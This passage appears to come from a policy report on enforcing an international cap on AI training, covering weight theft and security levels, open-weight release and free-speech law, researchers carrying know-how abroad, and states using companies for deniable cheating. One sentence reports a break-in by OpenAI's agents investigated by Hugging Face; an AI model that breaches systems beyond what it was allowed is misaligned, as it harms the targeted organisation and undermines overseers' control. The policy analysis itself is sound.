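The lag is a much weaker guide to what would happen under an agreement that also bound the open-weight developers. They keep up because they are free to train large models and, if the American accusations are right, to learn from closed ones. An effective training cap would stop them catching up, so a closed model from before the agreement might stay ahead for years. A leak would then do far more damage than it does today, because it would release something that nobody else was allowed to build. Guarding the old weights would therefore become more important as the rest of the agreement became more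 effective.

### How well laboratories guard their weights

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the American research institute RAND, provides the usual scale for judging that protection. It lists 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing staff to attacking the hardware supply chain, and defines five security levels by the strongest attacker each should stop.

| Level | Attack it should withstand | Rough size of the attack |
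|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One hobbyist with up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One skilled hacker, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading cyber powers | 100 people, about a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of those powers | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

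Nevo and colleagues judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

It is hard for outsiders to judge how secure the laboratories were in 2026, because they have good reason to keep the details of their defences secret. Anthropic gave one of the clearer indications in May 2025, when it adopted stricter security for its new model. The company aimed to stop criminal groups and most other attackers, but not states that specifically targeted it or highly sophisticated insiders. That goal corresponds roughly to SL3, though it is the company's own description rather than the finding of an independent audit. If that level of security was still typical in 2026, a major intelligence service determined to steal a laboratory's weights could probably have done so.

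Governments would struggle to guarantee that no rival state would steal a model, but they could reasonably promise to make companies meet a stated security level. Verification adds another risk, because the MIRI draft gives inspectors continuing physical access to chips, and an inspector might copy the weights. Baker and colleagues therefore treat protecting models, data and code as a condition for any verification system.

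### Whether to allow open release, and whether governments could ban it

In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. They acknowledged the risks but argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. That summer, for example, when Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, the safeguards on closed models blocked its work as a suspected attack, so it turned to open-weight models.

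AISI adds that users can run an open model privately, adapt it to their needs and be sure the provider won't change it, and that some safety research requires the weights. Open models are also cheap, which helps criminals as much as researchers. One attempt at AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with a leading closed model and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Supporters of restriction argue that a closed developer can still detect misuse and ban accounts after release. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and it banned the accounts. It could detect this only because the model ran on systems it oversaw. Both sides have commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Anthropic, which did not sign the letter, sells access to closed ones.

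The argument for open release is strongest when others can guard against a model's dangers in time, as they can with many software flaws. It is weaker for models that could help someone make biological weapons, because a defence could take years to develop. Since a release cannot be undone, a sensible rule would require tests for such dangers before publication and leave most models unrestricted.

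Washington was considering a ban on open-weight models in August 2026, according to *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* (Udinmwen, 2026). The US Constitution's protection of free speech would be an obstacle. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule requiring him to get an export licence before publishing an encryption program. A federal judge held in 1996 that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech. An appeals panel agreed in 1999 that the licensing rule was unconstitutional, but the court withdrew that decision so that it could rehear the case. The government relaxed the rule before there was a final judgment. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court also held that the Constitution protects source code, but it did not strike down the export rules.

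*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) gave the government more room to restrict code. A magazine had posted a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The appeals court accepted that code is speech but upheld an order to remove the program, because the law targeted what the code did when it ran rather than the ideas it expressed.

Weights look harder to defend as speech than Bernstein's program, since no person wrote them and nobody can read them as an argument, but researchers do publish them so that others can study them. A court that followed *Corley* might uphold a ban on publishing models that had failed a test for dangerous abilities. It would be more likely to reject a ban on publishing every model above a certain size, because it would suppress many harmless ones.

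Export law currently offers little help. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 introduced controls on the weights of the largest closed models but exempted published weights. The government soon stopped enforcing the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of weights once they publish them.

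If an American court struck down a ban on publishing model weights as a restriction on speech, the United States would still be bound by a treaty promise to prevent publication. It could reduce that risk by relying more on a training cap, since running a thousand chips is harder to present as speech than publishing a file. American law would also reach few of the leading open-weight developers, because most are Chinese. China's government faces no comparable obstacle in its courts, but it has embraced open models and would have to give up a successful policy.

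## Researchers abroad and the knowledge they carry

A researcher can help a foreign laboratory catch up without taking any weights or other files, by explaining how to train a better model. The laboratory's training run may stay below the cap, and the researcher's help breaks an AI limit only if the agreement also covers knowledge, which is much harder to police than chips.

### What a researcher takes along

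The unpublished knowledge that researchers take abroad is more valuable than published methods, which are no secret because they are available to everyone. It includes which mixture of training data works, which settings keep a large run from failing halfway, and which promising ideas their company has already tried and dropped. A researcher can remember much of this and pass it on in conversation.

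Practical skill is harder to pass on, but an employer cannot take it back. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called it tacit knowledge, because people who have it cannot fully put it into words. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of gas laser. None had succeeded from written sources alone, and all those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one. A laboratory that wants tacit knowledge therefore has to hire or visit someone who has it.

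Files are different, because copying them leaves a record that an employer or a court can examine.

AI know-how spreads even when nobody takes a file. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how it spreads through gossip, job changes and efforts to reconstruct methods from public hints. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several rivals followed within months, some using several times less compute. AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, so a new hire who can say which ideas failed saves the employer a lot of compute.

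### How know-how loosens a cap

Suppose a company's unpublished methods can train a model to a given level of ability with a tenth of the compute that public methods need. If a researcher took the company's methods to a laboratory abroad, the laboratory could train a model with 10^23 FLOP that would otherwise take 10^24.

The MIRI draft relies on an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, which is towards the low end of recent figures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review for governments, gives a range of two to six times a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated about three by tracking the cost of running open models and removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of ten, and MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*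 gives about twenty.

If the need for compute falls by a factor g each year, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today will fall to the draft's approval threshold of 10^22 after

years = log 100 ÷ log g

| Estimate | Annual gain (80 percent interval) | Years until 10^22 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| *The Price of Progress* | 3 | 4.2 |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2 to 6 (range, not an interval) | 2.6 to 6.6 |
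| Epoch AI | 10 (2 to 50) | 2.0 (1.2 to 6.6) |
| MIRI | 20 (2 to 200) | 1.5 (0.9 to 6.6) |

The data behind these figures are thin. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and the error bars on published estimates that Epoch AI found together spanned 1.1 to 300. The projections also assume that research continues at its present pace, but an effective cap would probably slow it, because testing a new method often takes a lot of compute.

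Know-how also cannot fully replace hardware. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that some of the most important innovations save more compute in larger runs. In its experiments, the transformer's advantage over an older design was 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. A method that a company perfected in runs of 10^26 FLOP might therefore save much less in a laboratory limited to 10^24, although these experiments were far too small to confirm this. Much of the measured progress may also come from better training data, and a researcher cannot memorise a dataset. Epoch AI doubts that copied methods can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute.

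That doubt concerns today's race, in which some companies have far more compute than others. If a cap kept everyone below 10^24 FLOP, hardware would be less of an advantage and know-how would matter more, so experienced researchers would become more valuable to any government or company that wanted to get ahead.

### Rules on sharing and taking

American export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Under this "deemed export" rule, a chip company may need a licence before a Chinese engineer in California can see certain designs. The rule restrains companies with something to lose, but it exempts published information, university research intended for publication, and permanent residents. It also covers much more knowledge about chips than about training language models. It burdens foreign staff and the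 companies that want to hire them. Epoch AI notes that the great majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, so a stricter rule might drive away people who would otherwise keep their knowledge in the country.

Trade-secret law applies whatever the thief's nationality. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer charged in 2024, is a Chinese citizen. He joined the company in 2019 and became a permanent resident of the United States in 2021. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he began uploading confidential files to a personal account in May 2022, and prosecutors eventually counted more than 1,000. While still at Google, he negotiated with one Chinese start-up and founded another, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document that described Google's computing platform and added, "we just need to replicate and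 upgrade it". While Ding was in China, an intern used Ding's badge so that he would appear to be at the office.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which the FBI called the first conviction of its kind involving AI, according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026). On 20 August the judge threw out the espionage counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended, when he took the files, that the Chinese government would benefit.

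On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison for the thefts. He must also pay over $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*. Hess (2026) reports in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* that the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him in October. He is appealing, according to MLex's *Former google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

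Prosecutors could convict Ding because he had copied files and was still in the United States. Had he memorised the main ideas and flown home, they would have had little to charge him with. Trade-secret law does not generally cover a worker's skill and experience, and California, where many AI companies are based, refuses to enforce most agreements that bar workers from joining a competitor. The freedom to change jobs helps companies recruit, but it also spreads know-how.

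Aggressive prosecution has its own drawbacks. The Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese espionage, in 2022 after several cases against academics had collapsed. In a survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, published in 2023 by Yu Xie and colleagues, 61 percent said they had thought about leaving the country.

When someone applies for a patent, the US government can issue a secrecy order, which forbids the inventor to disclose the invention. According to the annotations on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies site, the government has done so for hundreds of patents related to cryptography. A company that keeps its training methods secret doesn't apply for patents on them, so secrecy orders would not cover most training methods.

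The law on nuclear weapons goes further. Under the "born secret" doctrine, information about weapon design is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even someone with no access to official documents. In 1979 the US government obtained a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the doctrine is compatible with free speech. Applied to AI, the doctrine could make it a crime for researchers to publish their own ideas.

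### Keeping people at home, or following them abroad

China has begun to restrict foreign travel by its AI specialists. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, citing unnamed sources, reported that some founders, researchers and executives at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need official approval before going abroad. By September the authorities had extended the requirement to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026).

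Separate Chinese rules took effect on 15 September. People who violate controls on technology exports may be banned from leaving the country, and those who break the law abroad may be banned from leaving for six months to three years after they return, according to AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). A political scientist quoted in the article warned that officials could define the offences vaguely and adjust them easily.

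Travel limits can stop a specialist from taking a job abroad, which is how tacit knowledge usually moves. They do little to stop knowledge from spreading through online conversations or published papers. They may also backfire, since they give ambitious engineers a reason to emigrate before they are important enough to need permission. The United States tried something similar with Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology. In 1950 officials accused him of being a communist and took away his security clearance. They then kept him in the country for five years, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date. He left for China in 1955 and led its missile programme.

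A government can also apply its criminal law to its nationals abroad. Since October 2022, American citizens and permanent residents have needed a licence to help make advanced chips in China, and some executives of Chinese chip companies had to choose between their jobs and their American citizenship. Such laws work best on people who intend to come home, and even then they may punish a breach without preventing it. Virgil Griffith, an American programmer living in Singapore, spoke about cryptocurrency at a conference in North Korea in 2019, although the State Department had refused him permission. The FBI arrested him when he returned to the United States, and in 2022 a judge sentenced him to 63 months in prison.

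It would be even weaker against foreign staff. If a Chinese researcher leaves an American laboratory and goes home with only what he remembers, the United States cannot rely on nationality to regulate what he does there. A. Q. Khan was also a foreigner returning home when he took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan.

### He Jiankui's gene-edited babies

In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV. China's 2003 guidelines forbade implanting edited embryos but carried no criminal penalty.

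It is not entirely clear how much officials knew. Investigators in Guangdong province said that He had raised the money himself, deliberately evaded supervision and used a forged ethics certificate. The American news site STAT later found trial documents that listed government bodies among the funders, so the state may have paid for some of the work without understanding it. He had also confided in several foreign scientists, some of whom objected, but none exposed the project. It became public when the twins were some weeks old, after a journalist at *MIT Technology Review* found an entry in a register of clinical trials.

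In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan (about $430,000) for practising medicine illegally. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. In 2021 China made implanting edited embryos a crime. On the scale of government involvement used earlier, China looks negligent rather than unable, because it had a rule but breaking it had carried little risk.

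The He Jiankui case is a poor guide to breaches of a training cap. He needed a few colleagues, a cooperative clinic and inexpensive laboratory supplies. A lone researcher who wanted to exceed 10^24 FLOP would need over a million dollars to rent the chips and a cloud company that didn't ask what they were for. The case is a better guide to breaches of limits on research. Someone can test a new training method in small experiments and post the result online, and a government can't recall the idea once it is published, just as it can't undo the edits to the twins' genes.

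He Jiankui's case may make detection look too easy. He wanted recognition and had prepared videos to announce his success, but an AI company with a better training method would gain more by keeping quiet. Almost all of his profession also opposed him, whereas companies would compete to hire someone who invented a more efficient way to train AI.

### Research restrictions in the MIRI draft

The version of the draft on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies site restricts five kinds of research:

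- better or more efficient methods for making frontier models
- training spread over many locations, or designed for consumer hardware
- approaches to AI other than machine learning
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

An international office would class each activity as controlled or banned. Governments would have to monitor controlled research. They would also have to prevent everyone in their jurisdiction from doing banned research, and could not fund, host, teach or publish it themselves. The agency's director could change the boundary immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it.

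Each country would need an agency that knows the relevant researchers, punishes violations and takes reports of accidental discoveries. International staff could interview researchers, track their jobs and whereabouts, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues add that if inspectors found an unfamiliar method in an approved training run, it would be evidence of forbidden research.

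Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that governments would probably need some restrictions of this kind to hold AI back for more than a few months. He also sees an advantage in the small number of leading researchers, since a government would struggle to recruit many of them into a secret project unnoticed. The annotations to the draft cite David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a very large compute budget to develop a frontier model. An agency could keep track of 150 people, but would find it much harder to track the tens of thousands who might contribute a smaller improvement.

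The most serious objection is that the restrictions are too broad. The first category includes anything that makes AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use, so a student who found a way to halve a model's electricity consumption might need clearance. Some safety research also changes how developers train models, so it might be restricted too. Scher and colleagues want the restrictions to be as narrow as possible, but officials who fear missing a dangerous idea would have reason to interpret them broadly. The ban on teaching and publishing would also raise the free-speech question that *The Progressive* case left open.

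Barnett, who works at MIRI and helped write the draft, largely concedes that verification is the other weak point. Interviews fail if researchers move to countries that will not cooperate. States that keep inspectors out of military data centres may also keep them away from classified research. If AI systems learn to do the research, monitoring researchers will achieve much less.

So many people could break a limit on research unnoticed that negotiators would do better to require reasonable effort from states than a guaranteed result. The ban on widely distributed training has the strongest case, because that technique directly helps people avoid inspection and the ban would affect far fewer researchers than one on efficiency research.

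Governments could also pay researchers to do other work. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States and its partners funded the International Science and Technology Center, which gave former weapons scientists civilian work. In a survey of 602 Russian scientists that Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber published in 2005, about a fifth said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea or Iran, but scientists with Western grants were less willing. AI researchers would cost more to support than the weapons scientists did. Epoch AI puts junior research salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic at around $350,000 a year, so supporting 10,000 people at that rate would cost $3.5 billion a year.

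## State-linked firms and deniable cheating

In deniable cheating, a government that wants to break an AI limit does so through a company it can disown. The company trains the forbidden model, and the army or an intelligence service uses it. If inspectors find out, ministers claim to be surprised and promise to investigate the company as a private offender. Breaches by cloud customers, leakers and departing researchers differ because they can happen against the government's wishes.

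Getting the model to the state may be the riskiest step, because a secret contract or a transfer of weights leaves records and witnesses. The company could avoid this by publishing the weights for the army to download, but rival armies could then download them too.

### What ties a company to a state

A government can influence a company in several ways. If it owns a stake, it can appoint directors. It can threaten to withdraw loans, subsidies or contracts. Party officials or former intelligence officers inside the company can pass on the government's wishes without a written record. The law may also let the government compel the company to help.

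China has more legal power than the United States to compel its firms and citizens. Its National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with intelligence work, and a company has little hope of resisting such a demand in court. American agencies can serve secret orders on communications companies under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, but a special court supervises them, and the orders cover information rather than the training of a model.

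The table ranks six companies from the strongest ties to the weakest. The order is a rough judgement.

| Company | Main ties to its government | Could the government disown it? |
|---|---|---|
| CETC (China) | State-owned electronics group; its Party committee has a say in major decisions; a leading supplier of AI to the army | Hardly |
| ByteDance (China) | Private, but in 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1 percent of a main subsidiary and the right to name one of its three directors | With difficulty |
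| JOUAV (China) | Sells drones and AI software with military uses | Easily, but a drone maker is an unlikely place for a frontier training run |
| DeepSeek (China) | Private, first financed by its founder's hedge fund; some staff need official approval to travel abroad | Fairly easily |
| OpenAI (US) | Pentagon contract; a former head of the National Security Agency joined its board in 2024 | Fairly easily |
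| Anthropic (US) | Had a Pentagon contract until the two fell out in 2026 | Easily, but it has refused government demands |

JOUAV is one of the smaller Chinese companies that Defense One (2025) describes. A crew without military training could use its equipment on a fishing boat to pick out ships beyond the horizon.

CETC has the strongest ties to the state but would make a poor proxy, since nobody would believe that Beijing had lost control of it. A cheating government would do better with a company that is private on paper, depends on official favour and already has plenty of chips. China and the United States both have such companies. State ownership also exists in the United States, where the government took about a tenth of the chip maker Intel in August 2025. Maurer writes in *Cyber Mercenaries* (2018) that statements by Chinese and Iranian officials suggest they see certain Western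 companies as tightly tied to their governments. Beijing and Washington would therefore be about equally suspicious of each other's denials.

### Military-civil fusion

China calls its policy of drawing civilian companies and universities into defence work military-civil fusion. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) traces the policy's origins to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state-owned arms makers to produce civilian goods as well. Hu Jintao introduced the fusion strategy in 2007. Under Xi Jinping, its aims include giving the army access to civilian technology and making arms suppliers compete. Officials have used the term less in public in recent years, but the goals appear unchanged.

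China's cabinet, the State Council, applied the policy to AI in its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan of July 2017. The plan called for regular contact between research institutes, universities, companies and the arms industry, and for AI to support command decisions, war games and military equipment. It also encouraged strong civilian research teams to join major defence projects. The plan relies on coordination and encouragement, and gives officials no general power to order a company to train a particular model.

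To find out who supplies the army, McFaul and his co-authors at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the army published in 2023 and 2024. The contracts went to 1,560 organisations, and the researchers looked closely at the 338 that had won at least two. Nearly three-quarters of these were companies that reported no state ownership, and two-thirds of those companies were founded after 2010. But state-owned groups and research institutes with defence ties took eleven of the top fifteen places.

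Most of the contracts were small. The 2,090 notices that listed a value totaled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. That average is less than a fifth of the lowest estimate given earlier for renting enough chips to pass 10^24 FLOP. The notices also cover drones, logistics and virtual reality, not just language models, so they are poor evidence that the army was paying private companies to train frontier models. The army may do so under classified contracts, which the data exclude.

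McFaul and colleagues relied on companies' own accounts of their ownership, and believe many of the supposedly independent ones have indirect or hidden ties to the state. They also could not tell whether the fusion policy had caused the trend. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* found the army's requests for proposals strikingly explicit about sensitive technology, probably because the army wanted to reach commercial suppliers outside the traditional arms industry. But the South China Morning Post's *Why red tape is a bigger challenge than US* reports that bureaucracy and corruption still hold private suppliers back.

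The Chinese army regularly buys AI from private companies, but a company that competes for its contracts is not necessarily under its command. The prospect of a contract can also lead a company to breach limits without being ordered to. It might exceed a training cap, for example, because it hopes to sell the army a better model. If officials had signalled that they would buy such a model without asking how it was trained, they would share the blame even though they gave no instruction.

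### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The United States has also tried to make an AI company serve its military needs, and much of the attempt was public. The Pentagon began using Anthropic's model Claude in March 2025 and insisted that September on having it for "all lawful uses", according to Anthropic's account in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

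In late February 2026 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a deadline. Froman writes in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad* that the Pentagon threatened either to invoke the Defense Production Act, which would let the government "effectively commandeer Claude", or to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label it had never before applied to an American company. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was indispensable and the second that it was a danger. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to comply.

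The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise defence orders, and to hand over information about their industry. In 2023 President Biden used the information-gathering power to order developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. It is unclear whether the Act could force a company to supply a model without its usual restrictions. The regulations let a supplier reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale.

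Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) reports that Anthropic was losing a $200 million contract, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth appeared to threaten to bar all the Pentagon's suppliers from dealing with it, which could have cut Anthropic off from its cloud and chip suppliers. OpenAI quickly signed a contract in Anthropic's place, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, later sought to amend the deal, which he admitted looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

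Anthropic sued, and two courts reached different results. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one of Hegseth's designations and blocked both Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and Hegseth's order to contractors. She found that the government had wanted to make a public example of the company for criticising it, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a second designation, made under a different law. The majority thought it reasonable to fear that an overly restricted model might shut down during a military operation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

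Under that ruling, a company can be a supply chain risk even if it means well. The judges wrote that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, did not think the law covered a contractor that enforces its restrictions openly and honestly. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that American companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) judged that the full court would probably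 agree to a rehearing.

The dispute makes it harder to believe that Washington could quietly order any AI company it chose to cheat. Anthropic refused, told the public why and won part of its case in court. But the government found a willing replacement within days, and a state needs only one willing company to build a forbidden model. Anthropic was also defending limits it wanted to keep, whereas a company that already wanted to train beyond a cap would need much less persuading.

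American officials also have considerable power to stop a leading AI company. In June 2026, a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw two of its models from public release. After that, the US government could hardly claim to be unable to stop a similarly prominent company that openly broke an AI limit.

### Delegating, orchestrating and sanctioning

Governments have more experience of using private hackers than private AI laboratories. Maurer's book examines governments' relationships with hackers in the United States, Iran, Syria, Russia and China. According to *Projecting Power*, Mannan's (2020) review of the book, Maurer distinguishes three ways a state can benefit from a proxy, meaning someone outside the government who acts to its advantage.

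A state delegates when it gives the proxy a task and keeps close control of the work. US Cyber Command, for example, hires private companies whose staff need top-secret clearance and may not work remotely. To delegate a training run, a state would secretly order a model of a certain size. Officers would check progress during the month of training and collect the weights at the end. The government would get the model it wanted, but the arrangement would leave behind a contract, a payment and perhaps dozens of people who knew about it. The run would probably count as the state's own act under the legal tests of control.

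Some states try to hide this kind of control behind a working business. According to American prosecutors, North Korea used the company Chosun Expo as a front for hacking. The company employed a man they charged over attacks including the theft of $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank. It also sold software and other services to ordinary customers, while a political attaché kept watch on the staff. An AI start-up with real clients could hide a forbidden run the same way.

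In orchestration, the state supports people who already share its aims. Iran's Revolutionary Guards, for example, gave resources to hackers who were already politically motivated. In AI, a state might give a company that wants to build a bigger model a cheap loan from a state bank, discounted electricity and priority access to scarce chips. Nobody would tell the company to exceed 10^24 FLOP, but officials would expect it to. If officials knowingly paid for the training run, the breach was deliberate, even though a court might not attribute it to the state.

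Maurer calls the loosest relationship sanctioning, in the sense that the state knowingly permits what the proxy does. After Estonia moved a Soviet-era statue out of the centre of its capital in 2007, a pro-Russian youth movement knocked Estonian banks, newspapers and government websites offline. Maurer says the Russian authorities consciously overlooked this. A government could sanction a training run by not sending inspectors when a thousand registered chips were busy for a month. Tolerating a breach in this way takes almost no effort and leaves little evidence, but the government cannot choose what the company trains and must still find a way to get the model.

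A state gives up some deniability whenever it tightens control over its proxies. Proxies have their own interests and may take risks that their sponsor never wanted. Governments respond by screening them, monitoring them or setting several to compete, and each precaution creates more records and witnesses. An AI company would be a particularly awkward proxy, because it would hold the model weights and could sell or publish them.

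Some governments turn to hackers because they cannot recruit enough skilled people themselves. That motive is stronger in frontier AI, where private companies have most of the chips and leading researchers. Maurer adds that a UN group of experts from fifteen states, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed in 2013 that states must not use proxies to commit internationally wrongful acts. In 2015, a second group said that states should also try to keep private actors from using their territory for such acts. Negotiators could copy both rules into an AI agreement. They could also forbid governments to use any model that a company had trained in breach of the limit, which would remove much of a government's reason to ignore the breach.

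### Would only China cheat?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that AI limits would bind the United States but not China. They say American companies would obey the rules "more or less" because US law backs treaties, while Communist Party leaders would make sure that Chinese companies did not. In their view, Beijing favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat and because it gains from slowing a competitor that is ahead. They compare this to Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and to Soviet conduct during the Cold War, and they want Washington to restrict China's access to chips instead of negotiating.

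Dodge and Hochberg are right that American institutions make secret cheating harder. An American company that received an improper order could go to court or to Congress, and its employees could go to the press. A Chinese company has much weaker protection, and no independent Chinese court could hold the leadership to a treaty. Chinese leaders could therefore cheat at less risk, but this doesn't show that they have decided to. Dodge and Hochberg base their claim about intent on China's record on trade agreements and its wider ambitions, and they give no example of Chinese leaders telling an AI company to break an international commitment.

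Their argument also assumes that Chinese companies do what the Party wants. Often they don't, and ministries and local governments pull in different directions:

- In 2021 the ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York, although China's internet regulator had reportedly urged it to wait. The regulator opened an investigation within days and later fined Didi about $1.2 billion.
- In 2016 environmental officials in the city of Xi'an stuffed cotton gauze into air-quality monitors to improve the readings they sent to Beijing. A court later jailed them.
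- A district government in Wuhan backed a chip company, Hongxin, that promised to invest more than 100 billion yuan. It collapsed without making any chips, and in 2020 China's planning agency publicly criticised local governments for rushing into such projects.

All three cases suggest real failures of control, and the Wuhan case involved a technology that Beijing considered vital. A mayor who wanted a local AI champion might well help it hide a training run from the central government. The Didi case shows that Beijing can act quickly against a famous company once it decides to. Beijing could therefore claim ignorance more believably about a provincial start-up than about DeepSeek or Alibaba.

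The other half of the claim, that American companies would obey, also needs qualification. Uber used a program called Greyball to identify city inspectors and show them cars that did not exist. Elon Musk's company xAI ran dozens of gas turbines at its Memphis data centre without air permits, relying on a disputed exemption for temporary equipment. Dodge and Hochberg themselves report that customers in China could still reach OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud after OpenAI nominally ended access there. They disclose that Claude wrote most of the part of their article that contains this example. American companies have also evaded chip controls.

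An American government may also choose not to enforce a law. In 2024 Congress required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or have it removed from American app stores, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. President Trump then told the Justice Department not to enforce it and repeatedly renewed that instruction while he arranged a sale. Apple and Google restored the app after the government assured them they would face no penalty. A future president could do the same for a company that exceeded a training cap, but the government would be tolerating the breach too openly to deny it.

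The United States has also used a company for deniable operations. From 1970 the CIA secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, at first jointly with West German intelligence. The company sold rigged machines to more than 100 governments, and most of its employees did not know who owned it. The full story came out only in 2020. Crypto AG broke no arms control treaty, but American courts and newspapers did not prevent the deception.

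These cases support three different expectations of what would happen under an AI limit.

| View | Where breaches would mostly occur | What governments would do about them |
|---|---|---|
| China's leaders cheat and American companies obey | In China, at companies with good chips and military customers | Beijing obstructs inspectors and keeps the model; Washington prosecutes the few American offenders |
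| Beijing cannot fully control its companies | In China, at provincial companies with local protectors | Local officials hide the breach; Beijing punishes them when it finds out, often in a sudden campaign |
| Both governments indulge favoured companies | In both countries, at companies that matter for defence | Each delays enforcement or reinterprets the limit |

More than one of these views can be correct. Beijing might lose track of a start-up in one province while protecting a military supplier in another. The second view best fits the record on small and local companies. The third seems more likely than the first for the leading laboratories, because both governments watch them closely and each has the means to stop them and a reason not to. Dodge and Hochberg's view would be more plausible if Beijing regularly punished companies for breaking its own AI rules but never for breaking the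 international limit.

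## Two precedents: banned CFC-11 from China and the Khan network in Pakistan

In the 2010s, Chinese factories made and used CFC-11, a gas China had promised to eliminate, and most other governments accepted that this was a failure of enforcement. From the late 1980s, A. Q. Khan, the head of a Pakistani state laboratory, sold nuclear technology to three countries, and Pakistan's claim that he acted alone is still disputed. In both cases, other governments had to judge whether the state was behind the breach or had failed to stop it. A state that suspects a rival of breaking an AI limit through a company would have to make the same judgment.

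### A banned gas that declined too slowly

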